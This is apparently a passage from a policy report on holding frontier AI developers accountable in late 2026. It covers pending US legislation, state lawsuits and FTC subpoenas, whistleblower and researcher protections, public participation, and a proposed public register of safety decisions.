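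As of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two committees in July. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will have only 56 of the 60 senators usually needed to end debate, and Trump can veto what they pass.

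### Lawsuits and federal inquiries

State attorneys general are suing developers without waiting for Congress to act. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight had sued OpenAI that month, following Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. On 16 November California sued over the Hugging Face break-in, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on policy. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

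The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. The FTC has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception, even when no law required the promise, and it could apply the same reasoning to broken promises in a safety framework or the White House accord. But it is hard to prove that a company lacks "robust" controls, so a precise promise exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one. According to AI Central, the FTC's chairman has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, so the agency may not press for what safety advocates want.

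If a lawsuit gets past the early stages, each side must hand over relevant documents, which can include records that no evaluator could demand, and witnesses testify under oath. In the New York Times' copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made public the founders' early emails and testimony by Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist. In a suit by California, the state's lawyers could question engineers whom OpenAI would not have chosen to speak to an outside evaluator such as Apollo Research.

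The public may still learn little from a lawsuit. Courts often let companies keep commercial secrets under seal, cases take years, and a settlement can end the questioning. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers without disclosing the terms. A court can also act only when a plaintiff has a legal claim, which usually means the harm has already happened.

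### Can lawsuits make developers less candid?

Suppose Tern sends Larkfield its 12 successful attacks, and a criminal later uses one of them. The victims' lawyers could use Tern's report to show that Larkfield knew about the weakness. Larkfield's lawyers might therefore advise it to give the next evaluator less access, discuss faults by telephone and run internal investigations through the legal department. Legal privilege could then protect many of the resulting documents. At Anthropic, METR already cannot publish privileged information and may not even be able to see it.

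Regulators could also target evaluators. AI Central reported that the FTC planned to demand testimony from METR, though the agency has not confirmed this. Developers' employees will probably speak more carefully to evaluators if they expect a regulator to read the interview notes.

The threat of lawsuits can make AI companies less candid, though nobody has measured by how much. But a developer that expects to defend its safety measures in court also has a reason to have a credible outsider test them first. It has a reason to act on the results too, because ignoring a written warning looks worse to a jury than never having received one.

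American law already protects candour in some settings. Plaintiffs cannot use a company's later repairs to prove that it was negligent, so Larkfield can fix its filter without admitting fault. In aviation, they cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence in a claim for damages, although they can obtain and use most of the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could exclude an evaluator's opinions but leave the logs and test results available. Victims would lose some expert help, so the rule would be easier to justify for investigations whose findings become public.

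### Protection for employees who speak

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

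SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. External evaluators are not on the list, so an employee who gives METR information without permission gets no clear protection from the law, whatever the truth about OpenAI's October dismissals. Adding licensed IVOs to the list would make embedded evaluation much more useful.

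Federal proposals have moved backwards on whistleblower protection. The House sponsors' earlier draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), included protections for AI whistleblowers against retaliation, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none. AB 1405 protects a different group, the employees of registered auditors, who might otherwise lose their jobs for revealing that their firm had softened a report.

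The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and the Commission runs an anonymous reporting channel. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, for example if they first reported to the authorities and received no adequate response in time.

### Protection for researchers outside the company

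Anyone with an account can test a public model, but developers' terms often forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards. A researcher who tries could lose the account and, in principle, face a claim under computer crime or copyright law. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and disclose dangerous findings responsibly.

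American law only partly protects researchers who test AI systems. The Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research as hacking, but this policy does not bind companies, and research on bias or harmful advice may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for AI research. It concluded that the main obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, which copyright law cannot change.

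The European code goes further, with signatories promising to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models with systemic risk, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for publishing their findings, provided that the evaluators respect user data, do not endanger the public and follow the developer's disclosure policy. But the developer sets the criteria for selecting evaluators, so a student with an ordinary account gets much less from these promises than an established institute.

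### Does the public have a voice of its own?

In most of these arrangements, someone else questions developers on the public's behalf. SB 53 lets anyone report a critical safety incident to the state, and the FRONTIER Act would let anyone report one to the Commerce Department. Officials must review the reports that developers submit, but they may ignore the rest. This spares them from reviewing many trivial complaints, but a person who reports a real danger has no right to a reply.

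European law does slightly better, because anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority. The patient in the allergy example could therefore complain about Wardnote's tool. But only a business that builds on Larkfield's model, such as Wardnote, has a formal right to complain to the Commission about Larkfield.

Consultations involve the public earlier. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Commerce Department would have to publish its draft rules, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. California's SB 813 requires working groups to include engineers from competing companies and AI safety experts, but not randomly chosen citizens. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention that companies also consult the public, as Microsoft did in September 2026 when it opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment. Companies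 and campaign groups have staff to write such comments, but most people never hear that they can submit them.

Citizen panels try to represent the public by recruiting a cross-section of the population. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the results. Such exercises can show what people want, but the company chooses the question and can ignore the answers. A panel would be closer to a forum in Bovens's sense if the developer had to provide the evidence the panel asked for and respond to its recommendations in writing.

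The public can put pressure on developers through elections and juries. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and the incoming majority is planning investigations of AI companies. But a vote is an imprecise way to object to a particular model's safeguards. A jury can judge a specific decision after hearing evidence from both sides, so it is the closest thing the public has to a direct forum, though most lawsuits end before a jury hears them.

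### A public register of decisions

All these forums would work better if outsiders knew who had decided what. In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that developers record every consequential decision, including those about training and AI agents' permissions, before acting on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. The developer would later add the outcome.

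A supervisor outside the company would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Suppose a Larkfield researcher objects that 12 attacks in 100 still succeed, and the head of product releases the model anyway. The public summary would include the head of product's name, the fact that someone had warned against the release, and the outcome. The supervisor would keep the researcher's name confidential so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. The company could withhold sensitive content if it stated why and for how long, but it could not hide the existence of the record.

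The proposal asks developers to start by publishing such information voluntarily. Later contracts, and then law, would give the supervisor the power to stop a decision. The first step is easy because one company could take it without revealing technical secrets or slowing down. But until an outside supervisor exists, nobody can compare the summaries with the full records, so Larkfield could describe a fierce objection as a minor comment.

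A named decision-maker may also become a scapegoat for a decision that the whole company wanted. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the wider chain of evidence in the record and having reviewers examine the institution as well as the individual. Victims could use the register as evidence in a lawsuit, but that would give company lawyers a reason to keep its entries bland. Companies could also make the real decision in conversation and record it afterwards, unless the supervisor compared the entries with emails and system logs.

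### Voluntary arrangements or binding law?

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is that they have taken effect faster than the law and sometimes given evaluators more access. METR was working inside Anthropic about a month after the company promised to embed evaluators, whereas California's mandatory registration of auditors may still be more than a year away. No American statute entitles an evaluator to the access METR received. A company that has chosen its evaluator may also speak more freely than one that fears a fine, and either side can change an arrangement that works badly without waiting for a legislature.

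A premature law could also lock in the wrong tests. To avoid this, Fathom proposes putting a general standard in the statute and letting competing verifiers improve their methods. That is sensible, but honest experts could disagree enormously about whether a model meets the FRONTIER Act's standard, which is that its expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Developers might then prefer the verifier with the most optimistic view of the benefits.

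The argument for binding law is that voluntary arrangements fail when a company most wants to escape them. A developer can rewrite its framework, decline to renew an evaluator's access or, as Meta did in Europe, refuse to sign a code. Law can also help companies that want to be careful by imposing the same delay and expense on their rivals. Anthropic's reason for abandoning its promise to pause would be much weaker if every competitor had to pause in the same circumstances.

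Regulators in other fields show that developers can be held answerable. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies Bovens's three conditions for accountability to several ways of governing AI. He rates American medical-device regulation as strong on accountability because the regulator reviews evidence before approval, questions manufacturers and can order recalls. He considers voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest institutional design in his sample. The ratings are one person's judgement, and most approved AI devices do a single narrow task that reviewers can evaluate. The comparison therefore gives more support for granting a regulator power over frontier models than for expecting the regulator to use that power well.

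A law could require outside scrutiny and guarantee evaluators access, a right to publish and a written reply from the developer, while letting them choose their own tests. It would take time to have any effect. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers up to a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire a verifier. If Congress passed it early in 2027, some developers might not have a licensed verifier until the second half of 2028.
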